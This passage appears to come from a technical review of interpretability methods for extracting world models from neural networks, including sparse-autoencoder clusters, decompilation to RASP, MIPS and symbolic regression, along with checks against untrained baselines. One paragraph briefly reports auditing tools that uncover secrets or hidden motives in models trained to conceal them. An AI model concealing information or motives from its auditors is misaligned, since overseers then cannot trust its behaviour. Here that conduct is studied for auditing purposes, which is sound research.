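| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% | not tested |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% | not tested |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% | 0.42 |
| Three null clusters | 17, 47 and 51 | at most 22% | 0% | 0.15 to 0.36 |

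Five of the 13 real groups passed and none of the three null clusters did, which Levinson treats as the central result. This contrast is weaker than it looks because there were so few null clusters. If null clusters passed as often as real groups, all three would still fail about 23 per cent of the time. The null clusters also had more features than most of the real groups, so their coordinates had to beat the best of a larger set of features.

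The coordinates of a triangle can outperform every single feature without representing a belief state. They contain two independent numbers, so they can do better by combining two unrelated features. Levinson raises a similar possibility for 512_181, whose 26 features may capture several overlapping distinctions. A stricter test would compare the coordinates with models that use two or three of the group's features.

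In the steering test, Levinson pushed the activations towards a chosen corner and let the model continue the text. A second language model judged whether the continuation fitted a description of that corner. Four of the five groups never reached this stage because the judge could not recognise enough of their corners from the descriptions, even in unsteered text. The fifth, 768_596, had the highest score of any group, but a null cluster scored almost as high.

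The descriptions for 768_596 suggest that its corners stand for the third, first and second person. Steering worked best between the third-person and first-person corners. Of the samples near any corner, 78 per cent were near the second-person one, but the judge recognised that corner in only 7 per cent of unsteered samples. At each corner, a single feature accounted for at least 97 per cent of the group's activity. Separate automatic labels had described these three features as code-related terms, charitable organisations and conversational phrases, which hardly suggest grammatical person. Levinson presents these results as preliminary evidence and notes that language has no labelled data for checking such variables.

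### When one variable is spread over many features

The grouping step may also be a weak point. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied continuous concepts such as temperature, colour and the days of the week in the language model Llama3.1-8B. The activations for each concept lie along a curve or a curved surface. A small group of features could span the space containing that curve or surface, but the autoencoders the team trained spread each concept over many overlapping features. When the concept was the year, some features responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

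One study compared five ways to decide which features belong together, using three features for each of three known concepts. Similarity between the features' directions did not separate the concepts. Levinson's subspace method is more flexible, but it also uses only directions. Any three independent directions span a three-dimensional space, so directions alone cannot show that three features represent one variable.

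Statistics on which features are active together worked better. Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model from physics to estimate the direct link between each pair of features after accounting for all the others. Strong negative links count as well as positive ones, because features that cover different parts of the same curve are rarely active together. Without labels, they found groups of features for temperature, colour and political bias, plus one they had not known about, for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They still call the method an unreliable workaround, because many features respond to several things at once.

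Their results also show that the days of the week form a loop in the activations. The simplex assumption leaves out such shapes, and a fitted triangle would describe a loop badly.

### Planting a hidden variable in ordinary text

One way to know the true hidden states in realistic text is to add a hidden variable to it. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used Gemma-2-2B to write 400,000 short documents while steering the model at each token along one of eight unrelated sparse autoencoder directions. The active direction was the hidden state. At each token, the state stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring, so each state lasted about 20 tokens on average.

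Because the steering affected each token only through the current state and the visible text, Jerpelea could compute the exact beliefs of an ideal observer who knows the ring and Gemma's probabilities under each direction. A new 110-million-parameter transformer then learned from the text alone. A linear map from its activations to the observer's beliefs had an R² of 0.49 in the best layer. The map's top guess matched the true state 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for the ideal observer and 12.5 per cent for random guessing.

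Two control networks help to interpret these figures. One learned from unsteered text, and its activations barely encoded the beliefs. The other learned from text with the same eight directions, but each switch went to any of the other seven states with equal probability. It reached an R² of 0.41 on the ring documents, so most of the original network's score comes from recognising the directions, regardless of their order. The difference of 0.08 probably reflects knowledge of the ring, since it disappeared when Jerpelea tested only the part of each document before the first switch, where knowing the transitions gives no advantage.

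Jerpelea also tested whether the eight states form a ring in the activations. In a first analysis, the states' average activations formed one in the correct order. But shortly after a switch, a network may still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and these traces alone would produce a ring. When the averages included only text from before the first switch, the ring no longer appeared in the two directions of greatest variation.

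A weaker ring remained. Jerpelea fitted a circle to the eight averages in each of the 2,520 possible orders. The true order fitted best, which it did in neither control network, and it explained 38 per cent of the variation between the averages. That is modestly above the mean for all orders, which must be 2/7, or about 29 per cent, because a circle uses two of the seven dimensions in which eight points can vary. The ranking is good evidence that the network's geometry reflects the ring, but the ring is a small part of that geometry.

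This experiment still used labels, since Jerpelea fitted the map to known beliefs. The same network would be a useful test of a label-free search, because the analyst could compare its results with the planted variable. Levinson's settings would need to change first, because they allow at most seven corners and this variable has eight states.

### Translating activations into words

Other tools let the analyst ask about activations in ordinary language instead of testing a candidate state. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations, using about a million examples with known answers. They tested the oracles on models trained to hide information. When a model had to give hints about a secret word without saying it, an oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the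 best earlier method that used the model's internals. The analyst still has to know what to ask, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrongly without indicating their uncertainty.

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words without needing a question about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a description of a few short paragraphs and a second tries to rebuild the activation from it. The rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals. As a causal check, the team changed the planned rhyme in one description from "rabbit" to "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model by the difference between the two. This changed the model's rhyme about half the time. Anthropic's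 *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that automated auditors with this tool found a model's hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts without seeing its training data, compared with under 3 per cent for auditors with other tools.

A false description can still allow accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. Results from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support this, since false claims on the right topic helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones. The reconstruction objective also does not require readable text, so the team first trained both models on summaries written by Claude and penalised later departures from that style. The descriptions therefore start from what another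 language model would say about the input. Each description covers one activation and gives no rule for when two histories share a state, so an analyst who wants a state map still has to construct it from the descriptions.

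## How to turn a network into a program or an equation

A short program can keep the walker's position in a single variable, while a finite automaton needs a state for every position. An analyst can run the program on new histories and compare its answers with the network's. If the states are continuous, an equation can replace the program. But the analyst has to choose a language for the result first, which limits the world models the method can return.

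### From a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, presented MIPS, an automatic method that turns small recurrent networks into Python programs. With x for the input, h for the hidden vector and y for the output, such a network computes

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

yₜ = g(hₜ)

MIPS looks for exact formulas for f and g:

1. Train networks of different sizes and keep the smallest one found that solves the task perfectly on a large test batch.
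2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs.
3. Cluster the hidden vectors and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Tabulate the update rule, recording which label follows each combination of label and input. Do the same for the outputs.
5. Search for the shortest formula that reproduces each table, and put the formulas inside a loop.

Step 2 is possible because many sets of weights compute the same thing. If f is linear, we can multiply every hidden vector by an invertible matrix A, undo the multiplication before the output, and get the same answers. Training picks one of these sets more or less at random, so the weights look meaningless. MIPS chooses A so that the components of the hidden vector affect each other as little as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. For a network that adds up the last five inputs, the program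 extracted without this step has update rules such as "b − c − d − e + x + 480". With the step, the program stores the last five inputs in five variables and outputs their sum.

For step 3, suppose a hidden value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5k + 0.2 with k equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5, and MIPS replaces each value with its k. It extends this to vectors by comparing the volumes of lattice cells. If the clusters represent bits, MIPS tries every way of assigning bit strings to them and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 possible assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four, so this search works only for very small codes.

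One task is to output the running total of the inputs, which is the walker's count if R is 1, L is −1 and "stay" is 0. The extracted program starts a variable at 884, subtracts each input from it, and outputs 884 minus the variable. The program is correct, but its variable counts backwards from an arbitrary number because nothing in the hidden vectors determines which value represents a total of zero, or whether the value rises or falls as the total grows.

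The program for adding two binary numbers is easier to read. It keeps two bits, the latest digit of the answer and the carry:

new digit = carry XOR x XOR y

new carry = 1 if carry + x + y > 1, otherwise 0

This is the method children learn for adding on paper, in base 2. Nobody had told the network or MIPS about carrying.

Another network learned to predict the position of a simulated mass on a spring. The simulator stores a position and a velocity. The extracted program, once we remove its arbitrary constants, stores the current position p and the previous one:

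new p = p − previous p + input

This is the same law, because the difference between the two positions is the velocity. The program has no velocity variable, although a similar program for a mass without a spring does store the velocity.

The programs can also contain unnecessary states. Bitwise AND requires no memory, since each output depends only on the two current inputs. MIPS nevertheless returned a program with two stored bits and a six-clause formula in which one of the bits depends on earlier inputs. Working through the formula shows that this dependence never affects the output. The program is therefore correct but larger than the smallest possible automaton, so an analyst should merge equivalent states before interpreting it.

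### Why MIPS failed on 30 tasks

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that was given example inputs and outputs and three attempts to write the code, solved 30. This comparison is from January 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models. MIPS's 30 failures are more useful to an analyst, because Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly. In each of these cases, a network had learned the task but MIPS could not extract a working program from it.

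They describe two main causes of failure. Sometimes the hidden vectors nearly form a lattice, but noise puts a few of them at the wrong point. The table then contains a few wrong entries, and a search for a formula that fits exactly finds none, even if a person could guess the rule from the table. This happened when the task was to subtract one absolute value from another. Other networks compute with continuous quantities, so there is no lattice to find. Networks that report which number has occurred most often failed for this reason.

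The failures also show how narrow the method was. MIPS recovered addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. It also failed on balanced brackets. Its formula search includes a remainder operation, so the modular rules should have been easy to write down, and the trouble with them probably arose earlier, in finding the discrete code. The networks were also tiny. The longest hidden vector had 81 numbers, and a single number was enough for 16 of the tasks.

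### From a transformer to a list of operations

Transformers do not work in a loop, so their programs need a different language. RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021, has operations that correspond to the parts of a transformer. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, use a dialect of it to translate trained transformers into programs. A program starts with two variables, which record the token and the position number at every place in the sequence. It then builds new variables with four operations:

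- Select gives a score to each pair of places, such as a high score wherever one token equals another.
- Aggregate turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of a variable over the current and earlier places.
- An element-wise operation applies the same function separately at each place.
- Project turns a variable into scores for the next token.

In symbols, with q and k for the two variables being compared and A for a matrix that belongs to the program, the score for places i and s is

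α(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s)

Select and aggregate together do the work of an attention head, and element-wise operations do the work of the layers between attention steps.

Transformers contain layer normalisation, which divides each activation vector by its standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on every entry in the vector, so we can't separate the contributions of different parts of the network. The translation is exact if we can replace the standard deviation with a constant without changing the outputs. The contributions then add together, and each path that information can take through the network becomes a separate variable.

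The number of paths grows quickly with depth. With four heads per layer and each element-wise operation split up by input, every layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. A four-layer network has 2,000 variables before its last layer, and each of the four heads there may compare any variable with any other, which makes 16 million select operations. The full program has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer network. Both networks had learned to name the most frequent letter in a string, and their programs simplified to the same three lines.

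To simplify the network, Huang and colleagues first intervene on it by putting an adjustable gate on each connection. Closing a gate replaces what flows through it with a constant, so the connection no longer carries information about the input. They train the gates to keep the outputs close to the original network's while leaving as few gates open as possible. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they first prune whole connections between components, then individual paths among those that remain, and finally individual select operations.

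The next step is to try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with entries from a small library, such as "the two tokens are equal" or "one place earlier". About a third of the select operations and 19 per cent of the element-wise operations could be replaced. The others stay in the program as tables of numbers or fitted functions, which a person has to interpret by looking at inputs and outputs.

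### A program that counts brackets

One of the networks learned which tokens may come next in a string of brackets nested up to four deep. This is almost the walker's world. An opening bracket is a step right, a closing bracket is a step left, and depths 0 to 4 are the five positions. The differences are that there is no "stay" and that the string may end whenever the depth is 0. In words, the extracted program is:

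1. Average all tokens so far with equal weights, which gives the share of each kind of token.
2. Apply an element-wise function to the shares.
3. Use the result directly as the scores for the next token.
4. Allow every token with a positive score.

The sequence always begins with one start marker, and its share tells the function how long the string is. Dividing the other shares by it recovers the counts:

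| String so far | Start marker | Opening | Closing | (Opening − closing) ÷ start | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | opening, end |
| ( ( | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 | opening, closing |
| ( | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | opening, closing |
| | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | opening, end |
| ( ( ( ( | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4 | closing |

The element-wise function is not in the library, so the program contains it as a fitted function. Huang and colleagues worked out its rule by inspecting examples. It allows an opening bracket if the depth is below 4, a closing bracket if the depth is above 0, and the end if the depth is 0.

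This program describes both the network's computation and the world behind its data. The state is the depth, which lines 1 and 2 compute from the history, so those lines contain the state map φ. The program has no transition rule, because it recounts the whole string at every step, but the rule is easy to derive from the count. MIPS instead returns an update rule, which one has to run from the beginning of a history to learn the state at its end.

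The program also suggests that the network will fail on sufficiently long strings. One bracket changes the shares by 1/11 after ten brackets but by only 1/151 after 150, so a network with limited numerical precision must eventually confuse neighbouring depths. This is consistent with Li and Cotterell's proof that such transformers cannot track the walker on histories of every length. The network was right on every test string of up to 100 tokens and on 98.3 per cent of strings of 101 to 150 tokens.

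A program can also solve a task without storing the state that a programmer would choose. To copy a list in which every item is different, a programmer would keep an index of the next item. The extracted program instead labels each place with the token before it, finds the place whose label matches the current token, and outputs the token there. This works because no item repeats, so the current token identifies the place in the list. When only pairs of items are unique, the extracted programs match two tokens.

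### How often the programs match their networks

Huang and colleagues call a program faithful if, on at least 90 per cent of test inputs, it makes the same predictions as the network at every relevant position. The table shows some of their results, in percentages, before and after they added the library.

| Task | Match after pruning | Match with library operations |
|---|---|---|
| More common of two bits | 100 | 100 |
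| Brackets up to 4 deep | 100 | 99 |
| Copying a list without repeats | 92 | 94 |
| Sorting numbers | 95 | 90 |
| Counting from one number to another, two-layer network | 94 | 86 |
| Three interleaved lists of bits, two-layer network | 92 | 80 |

The last two programs fall below the criterion when library operations replace the learned ones. The more readable versions describe these networks less well, so an analyst should report figures for both versions.

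Whether decompilation works depends largely on whether the network generalises to longer inputs. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Networks generalised on eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, and the researchers extracted a program for each of those eight but for none of the other three. The best networks generalised on 14 of 17 formal languages, and extraction succeeded for nine of those 14 but for none of the other three.

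They argue that networks which fail on long inputs have probably not learned a short algorithm, so there is nothing to extract. The evidence supports this only as a strong tendency. When they trained ten copies of a network for each of eight tasks, at least three copies that did not generalise still yielded faithful programs, and at least three that did generalise yielded none.

The brackets show how a failed extraction can mislead. Extraction worked for nesting depths of 2, 4 and 12 but not 3, even though the network for depth 3 made no errors at any length. Its layer normalisation could not be replaced by a constant. Since the other networks have a compact way to track depth, this one probably does too, but the program language cannot express it.

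For six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones, the team also tried matching the networks' behavior on short inputs only. This let them decompile three of the six. But the resulting programs stop matching the networks on longer inputs, so they can't be used to explain why the networks fail there.

Different networks trained on the same task often gave the same program. Ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter had seven different sets of surviving connections but all gave one program, because the program does not record which head or layer performs each step. One network's program changed during training, although the network did not get noticeably better. An early version used attention alone to copy lists with unique pairs, while the final version used an element-wise operation that combined three tokens at a time. A program extracted from one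 saved version of a network may therefore not describe the next.

### Code for single attention heads

We can't expect a short program to describe a whole network trained on ordinary text, because its behavior is too varied. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, extract code for one attention head at a time. They give a language model examples of which earlier tokens a head attends to and prompt it to write a Python function that predicts the attention pattern from the sentence. The model then revises the function once, based on the function's best and worst predictions. Writing 1,664 programs, one for every head in four models, cost about $150.

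They measure the fit by dividing the overlap of the two patterns by their union:

IoU = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

Here A is the head's matrix of attention weights and Â is the program's. Suppose that, for some token, a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token of the text and 0.1 on the subject of the sentence. A program that always picks the first token scores 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, although it misses the only part of the pattern that depends on the sentence. This matters because many heads attend mainly to the first token.

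Hayes and colleagues picked the best program for each head from the whole library, usually one written for a different head. The average IoU was 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.79 for Llama-3B. (An appendix gives lower averages of 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for TinyLlama.) Heads in BERT, which can also attend to later tokens, were much harder to fit.

To test the programs causally, the team used them to replace the heads' own patterns in the running models, starting with the programs that fit best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 per cent on average. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000 per cent by the time a tenth of the heads had been replaced, so the pattern matters to the models' predictions.

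Programs could replace 30 to 40 per cent of the models' original patterns without a significant drop in accuracy on question-answering tests. But deleting the same heads worked about as well until roughly half of the heads were gone in GPT-2, and a third in TinyLlama, so those tests are weak evidence that the early replacements captured anything. The perplexity results are better evidence, because deletion raised perplexity more than the programs did at every level of replacement in GPT-2 and Llama-3B.

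Even a program that perfectly predicted where a head attends would leave most of the model unexplained. It would not show what information the head copies from those positions or what later layers do with it. It may not describe how the head computes its attention either, because the program can run a grammatical parser on the raw sentence, while the head works from activations. The program also has no states that represent anything outside the text, so it may not be a model of the world. It can still be useful for finding heads worth studying.

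### Searching for a short formula

The last step of MIPS is a form of symbolic regression, which searches for the form of an equation as well as its constants, whereas ordinary regression only fits the constants in a form chosen beforehand. The analyst supplies the input variables and a list of operations, such as addition, multiplication and absolute value. Each formula is a string of symbols, and the goal is to find strings that fit the data without being too long.

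For short formulas, a computer can try every candidate. MIPS tests all valid strings of up to six symbols and stops at the first that fits 100 data points exactly. Longer formulas need a search that builds on earlier candidates. Programs such as Eureqa and PySR keep a population of formulas, change or recombine them at random, and favour those with low error for their length.

Data from a neural network are never exact, so error has to be traded against length. As an invented example, suppose a network predicts forces of 1.00, 0.26, 0.11 and 0.06 at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4:

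| Formula | Symbols | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 1 | 0.273 |
| 1/r | 3 | 0.163 |
| 1/(r × r) | 5 | 0.0034 |
| 1.001/(r × r) − 0.001 | 7 | 0.0031 |

The longest formula has the smallest error, but most people would choose the one above it. A common rule automates this choice by picking the formula that gives the largest fall in the logarithm of the error per added symbol. The falls for the three steps down the table are 0.26, 1.94 and 0.04, so the rule picks 1/(r × r). The two extra constants in the last row only fit the network's small mistakes.

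### Laws from graph networks

The search becomes hopeless when a formula has dozens of inputs, as it would for a whole solar system. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, avoided this by using graph networks, which split the problem into small functions before training starts. Write bᵢ for the known properties of body i, such as its position and mass. The network predicts the acceleration of body i as

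aᵢ = n( bᵢ, Σⱼ e(bᵢ, bⱼ) )

The function e takes two bodies and returns a list of numbers called a message. For each body, the network adds up the messages from all the other bodies, and the function n turns the total into that body's acceleration. Both e and n are small neural networks, and the same e applies to every pair.

This has the same structure as Newtonian mechanics, where the forces from all other bodies add up and the total, divided by the mass, gives the acceleration. If a message has as many components as a force and the network is accurate, each message must generally be a linear transformation of the force, possibly plus a constant, because adding messages must have the same effect as adding forces. When Cranmer and colleagues allowed longer messages, they penalised the use of message components so that only a few carried information. They then applied symbolic regression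 to the messages and recovered the force laws of their simulations.

They also trained a graph network on a simulation of dark matter and extracted a new formula for the matter's density. On data unlike the training data, the formula predicted better than the network. That is ideal for a physicist, but it is a problem for someone who wants to predict the network's behavior, because the formula and the network disagree on that data.

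In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2023) trained a graph network on real observations, rather than simulations, of 30 years of motion of the Sun, the planets and the large moons. Symbolic regression on the learned force returned Newton's law of gravitation. They did not give the network the masses, but it learned one number per body, and these numbers matched the true masses well.

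In both studies, the researchers supplied most of the world model. They decided that the world consists of bodies, that pairs of bodies interact and that the effects are additive. Lemos and colleagues also built in Newton's second and third laws and the assumption that physics is the same in every place and direction. The positions and velocities were inputs, so there was almost no state map to find. The researchers recovered the transition rule and one hidden property of each body that the architecture allowed for.

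Vafa and colleagues and Internò and colleagues ran formula searches on transformers trained on orbits, with much worse results. These transformers have no component that must represent force. Both teams also had to choose a quantity to look for, and they chose force, which is the wrong choice if a network represents each orbit by its ellipse.

### What each language assumes

Sun and Toneva distinguish an algorithm from an interpretation, which depends on the level of detail chosen to describe a computation. They found that defining when two explanations are equivalent without fixing this level leads to absurd results. The choice of language fixes the level. MIPS assumes that the hidden vectors represent a few bits or whole numbers. Decompilation assumes that contributions to the activations add up and that averages over tokens and positions are natural building blocks. Symbolic regression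 assumes that the analyst already has the right variables.

The variant of the walker's world in which a move past either end is legal but has no effect shows what difference this makes. In Python, with x equal to 1, −1 or 0, the transition rule is still one line:

position = min(5, max(1, position + x))

MIPS has no minimum or maximum operation, and it failed on both benchmark tasks that asked for the smallest or largest number so far. A program that only counts tokens cannot express the walker's rule, because the final position depends on the order of the moves. Starting from position 1, the history R, L ends at 1, while L, R ends at 2 because the wall blocks the first move. A transformer's program would have to use this order, perhaps by finding the last time the walker hit a wall. If extraction in one language returns a long program or none, the analyst should try a language with different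 operations before concluding that the network has no compact world model.

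## How to check that an extracted model is right

When a network is wrong about the world, a model extracted from it cannot match both the network and the world. Suppose a walker network was trained only on walks that never reached position 5. It gives R almost no probability at position 4, as if the line ended there. If one method extracts a line of four positions from this network and another extracts the true line of five, only the first model is right about the network.

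| History | Network allows R next | Four-position model | Five-position model | True line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, R | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| R, R, R | no | no | yes | yes |
| R, R, R, L | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| R, R, R, stay | no | no | yes | yes |

The four-position model matches the network but not the world. The five-position model describes the world correctly, but it mispredicts the network whenever the walker reaches position 4. Real extractions can go wrong in the same way as the five-position model. For example, Adriaensen and Maene's two-state machines described parity correctly but described their transformers badly.

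### A procedure

Comparing the extracted model with the world is therefore only one of four checks. The other three cover what the network outputs on new inputs, how it responds to interventions, and what training contributed.

1. Split the data before extracting anything. Build the model on one part, choose settings such as the number of states on another, and leave the rest untouched until the end.
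2. Compare outputs. Run the model and the network on the untouched inputs and count disagreements, then search for more among longer and less familiar inputs.
3. Intervene. Put the network's activations into a chosen state, make the same change in the model, and compare what follows. Repeat with the wrong state as a control.
4. Repeat the whole extraction on an untrained copy of the network and on shuffled labels. Only the improvement over both is evidence of learning.
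5. If there is an independent description of the world, compare the model with it and report that score separately.

Only the last step needs a description of the world, so the other steps can also be applied to a language model trained on internet text. An extracted model that passes every check may still not be the only one that fits, since many different explanations can fit even a tiny network.

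### Outputs on new inputs

Random tests can rule out common disagreements but not rare ones. If a model and a network agree on 1,000 random inputs, they may still disagree on about 0.3 per cent of all inputs, because a test of that size would miss a disagreement that rare about one time in 20. A network that relies on many local rules, as the Othello network seems to, may disagree with a compact model only in unusual positions.

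Measured agreement also depends on whether strings or tokens are compared. Huang and colleagues apply their 90 per cent criterion to whole strings. If 90 per cent of 100-token strings match, and errors are independent, the program and the network agree on about 99.9 per cent of tokens, so a paper could report either figure for the same program.

An analyst can search for disagreements between the network and the extracted model by adapting the look-ahead attack on chess networks, using the extracted model in place of the rules of chess. Any disagreement counts against the extracted model, even if the network is wrong about the world. Weiss and colleagues make a similar search part of the extraction. They always return the shortest counterexample available, because long ones often made the automaton much larger without helping it generalise.

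The result of a check also depends on how the analyst chooses tokens from the network's output. Balogh and Jelasity attacked the network trained on 10 million random games by playing the least expected legal move. The attack succeeded 52 per cent of the time when the network always played its top choice, and 94 per cent of the time when it sampled from its four most likely tokens. An extracted model that reproduces a network's top choices may therefore be a poor guide to how the network behaves under sampling.

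### Agreement under intervention

Interchange interventions can test an extracted model just as they test an algorithm written by hand. In the terms of *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), intervening on the network and then reading off the state should give the same result as reading off the state and then intervening on it. For the mistaken walker network, we could replace the activations for position 2 with those for position 4. The four-position model predicts that R will then become very unlikely. If R stays likely, the extracted model has the wrong internal states, even if it matches all of the network's ordinary outputs.

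This check also needs an untrained baseline, because flexible maps can match an algorithm even to a network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps began to succeed as a language model trained. It therefore makes sense to try maps of increasing complexity on both the trained and the untrained network, and to see whether the simpler maps work better on the trained one.

Richens and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that expecting an agent to adapt correctly to interventions comes close to assuming that it has a causal world model, so using such behaviour as proof of one risks circular reasoning. The objection is weaker when the purpose is to check a particular extracted model, because the analyst measures the agreement instead of assuming it and may find that it is poor.

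### Markovian Circuit Tracing

Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, applied most of these checks to small transformers. Their training data came from a hidden Markov model with four states and six visible symbols, which moved between states with these probabilities:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| State 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
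| State 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| State 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The experiment kept this table fixed and varied how much the symbols reveal. In the easy version, each of the first three states shows its favourite symbol at least 72 per cent of the time. In the hard version, it does so at most 25 per cent of the time, when pure chance would give 17. X trained five two-layer transformers at each of three levels and extracted a model from each:

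1. Record activations on a calibration set and group them into four clusters with k-means.
2. Match each cluster to a hidden state, using the true states of the calibration sequences.
3. Fix the clusters and their names, then assign the activations from untouched sequences to them.
4. Count how often each cluster follows each other cluster, which gives an estimated table T̂.

The score is the average divergence of the estimated rows from the true ones:

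D = ¼ Σᵢ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ ln( Tᵢⱼ / T̂ᵢⱼ )

A perfect table scores 0. A table with ¼ in every cell scores 0.367, and the best table that ignores the current state scores 0.304.

| States | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to observe | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.359 |
| Hard to observe | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.359 |

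In the easy case, the untrained transformers did almost as well as the trained ones, and the gap of about 0.006 could easily be chance (p = 0.32). This is probably because random weights still keep different recent symbols apart. If each symbol nearly identifies the state, clusters based on recent symbols will follow one another much as the states do. The extracted table is a fair description of the world, but it is not evidence that training created the structure, even though the easy case looks like the clearest success when compared with shuffled labels alone.

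The medium case gives better evidence, because training lowered the divergence in all five runs, by 0.049 on average (p = 0.009). X added the comparison with untrained networks in a revision, after the main experiment. Without that comparison, a weaker result would have looked like the strongest.

A high probe score can also be misleading. A linear probe recovered an ideal observer's beliefs from the trained network's activations with an R² of 0.925 in the easy case, but a probe on the untrained network did about as well, and so did one given only the last four symbols.

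The procedure was not a full extraction, because X supplied the true number of states and the labels that matched clusters to states, which an analyst of an unknown network would not have. The true table is also a hard target for a network that sees only past symbols, since even an ideal observer would name the current state correctly only 56 per cent of the time in the easy case and 38 per cent in the hard one.

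In the hard case, recovery fell to the level of random labels, perhaps because the networks had not learned to track the hidden state. X suggests a less simple explanation, that the networks may represent their predictions smoothly, without four distinct regions. Training stopped when a network's loss came within 0.02 nats of the ideal (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). With the hard symbols, even knowing the hidden state exactly would improve on a fixed guess at the symbol frequencies by only about 0.0185 nats. A network could therefore meet the target without using the history, and the networks trained on these symbols did no better than a fixed guess, averaging 0.0190 nats from the ideal. Their failure is thus weak evidence about networks that have learned to track a barely visible state.

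X also ran two intervention tests. The first replaced an activation with one from another sequence, either from the same cluster or from a different one, and measured how much the output changed. The second inserted a cluster's average activation to force a state, then measured how far the output was from that state's true symbol probabilities. Lower is better in the last three rows.

| Measurement | Easy | Medium | Hard |
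|---|---|---|---|
| Output change, same cluster | 0.0087 | 0.0073 | 0.0010 |
| Output change, different cluster | 0.2356 | 0.0795 | 0.0030 |
| Distance from target, no forcing | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
| Distance from target, right state forced | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
| Distance from target, wrong state forced | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

Forcing the right state cut the distance by 59 per cent in the easy case and by 43 per cent in the hard one. The hard case was a complete failure, though, because forcing the wrong state worked just as well there (last row).

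X took the activations for its swaps from a point called "resid_post_1", which by the usual numbering is the output of the second and last layer. If so, replacing the whole activation there replaces the network's prediction with the other sequence's. The swaps would then show that histories in one cluster lead to similar predictions, but not that any later computation uses the state.

X also describes a test that doesn't need the true states, so it would work on an unfamiliar network too. If the clusters are good states, the current cluster should help predict the next one, and the previous cluster should add little. In the easy case, knowing the current cluster reduced the prediction loss by 0.104 nats, and adding the previous cluster reduced it by only another 0.011. The two gains were 0.032 and 0.005 in the medium case, and close to zero in the hard one. A large second gain would suggest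 that the clusters merge states that the network keeps separate.

Clustering the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activations never improved the table, though X trained the autoencoder only briefly. A second transition table gave the same decline from easy to hard.

Baselines can also show that a check is useless. Levinson tested whether Gemma's next-token predictions differed more between the corners of a fitted triangle than within one corner. They did for all 13 real groups of features, but also for all three random groups, so passing this test isn't evidence of a belief state.

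### A learned pendulum

A model that predicts ordinary runs well may still respond poorly to interventions. In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained 35 copies of the agent TD-MPC2, in seven settings, to swing up a simulated pendulum. They scored the paths the agents' world models predicted on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is as bad as predicting no motion. The main baseline was a memoriser, which finds the most similar stored observation and replays what came next.

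They then changed the model's internal state and compared the resulting change in its prediction with the change in the real simulator. A score of 0 is perfect, and predicting no change scores 1. The table shows the range of averages across the seven settings.

| Steps ahead | Trained model, path score | Best baseline, path score | Error after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.43 to 0.74 | 0.33 to 0.52 | 0.84 to 1.05 |
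| 10 | 0.38 to 0.64 | 0.11 to 0.33 | 1.29 to 1.61 |
| 25 | −0.56 to 0.11 | 0 (no motion) | 1.73 to 2.27 |

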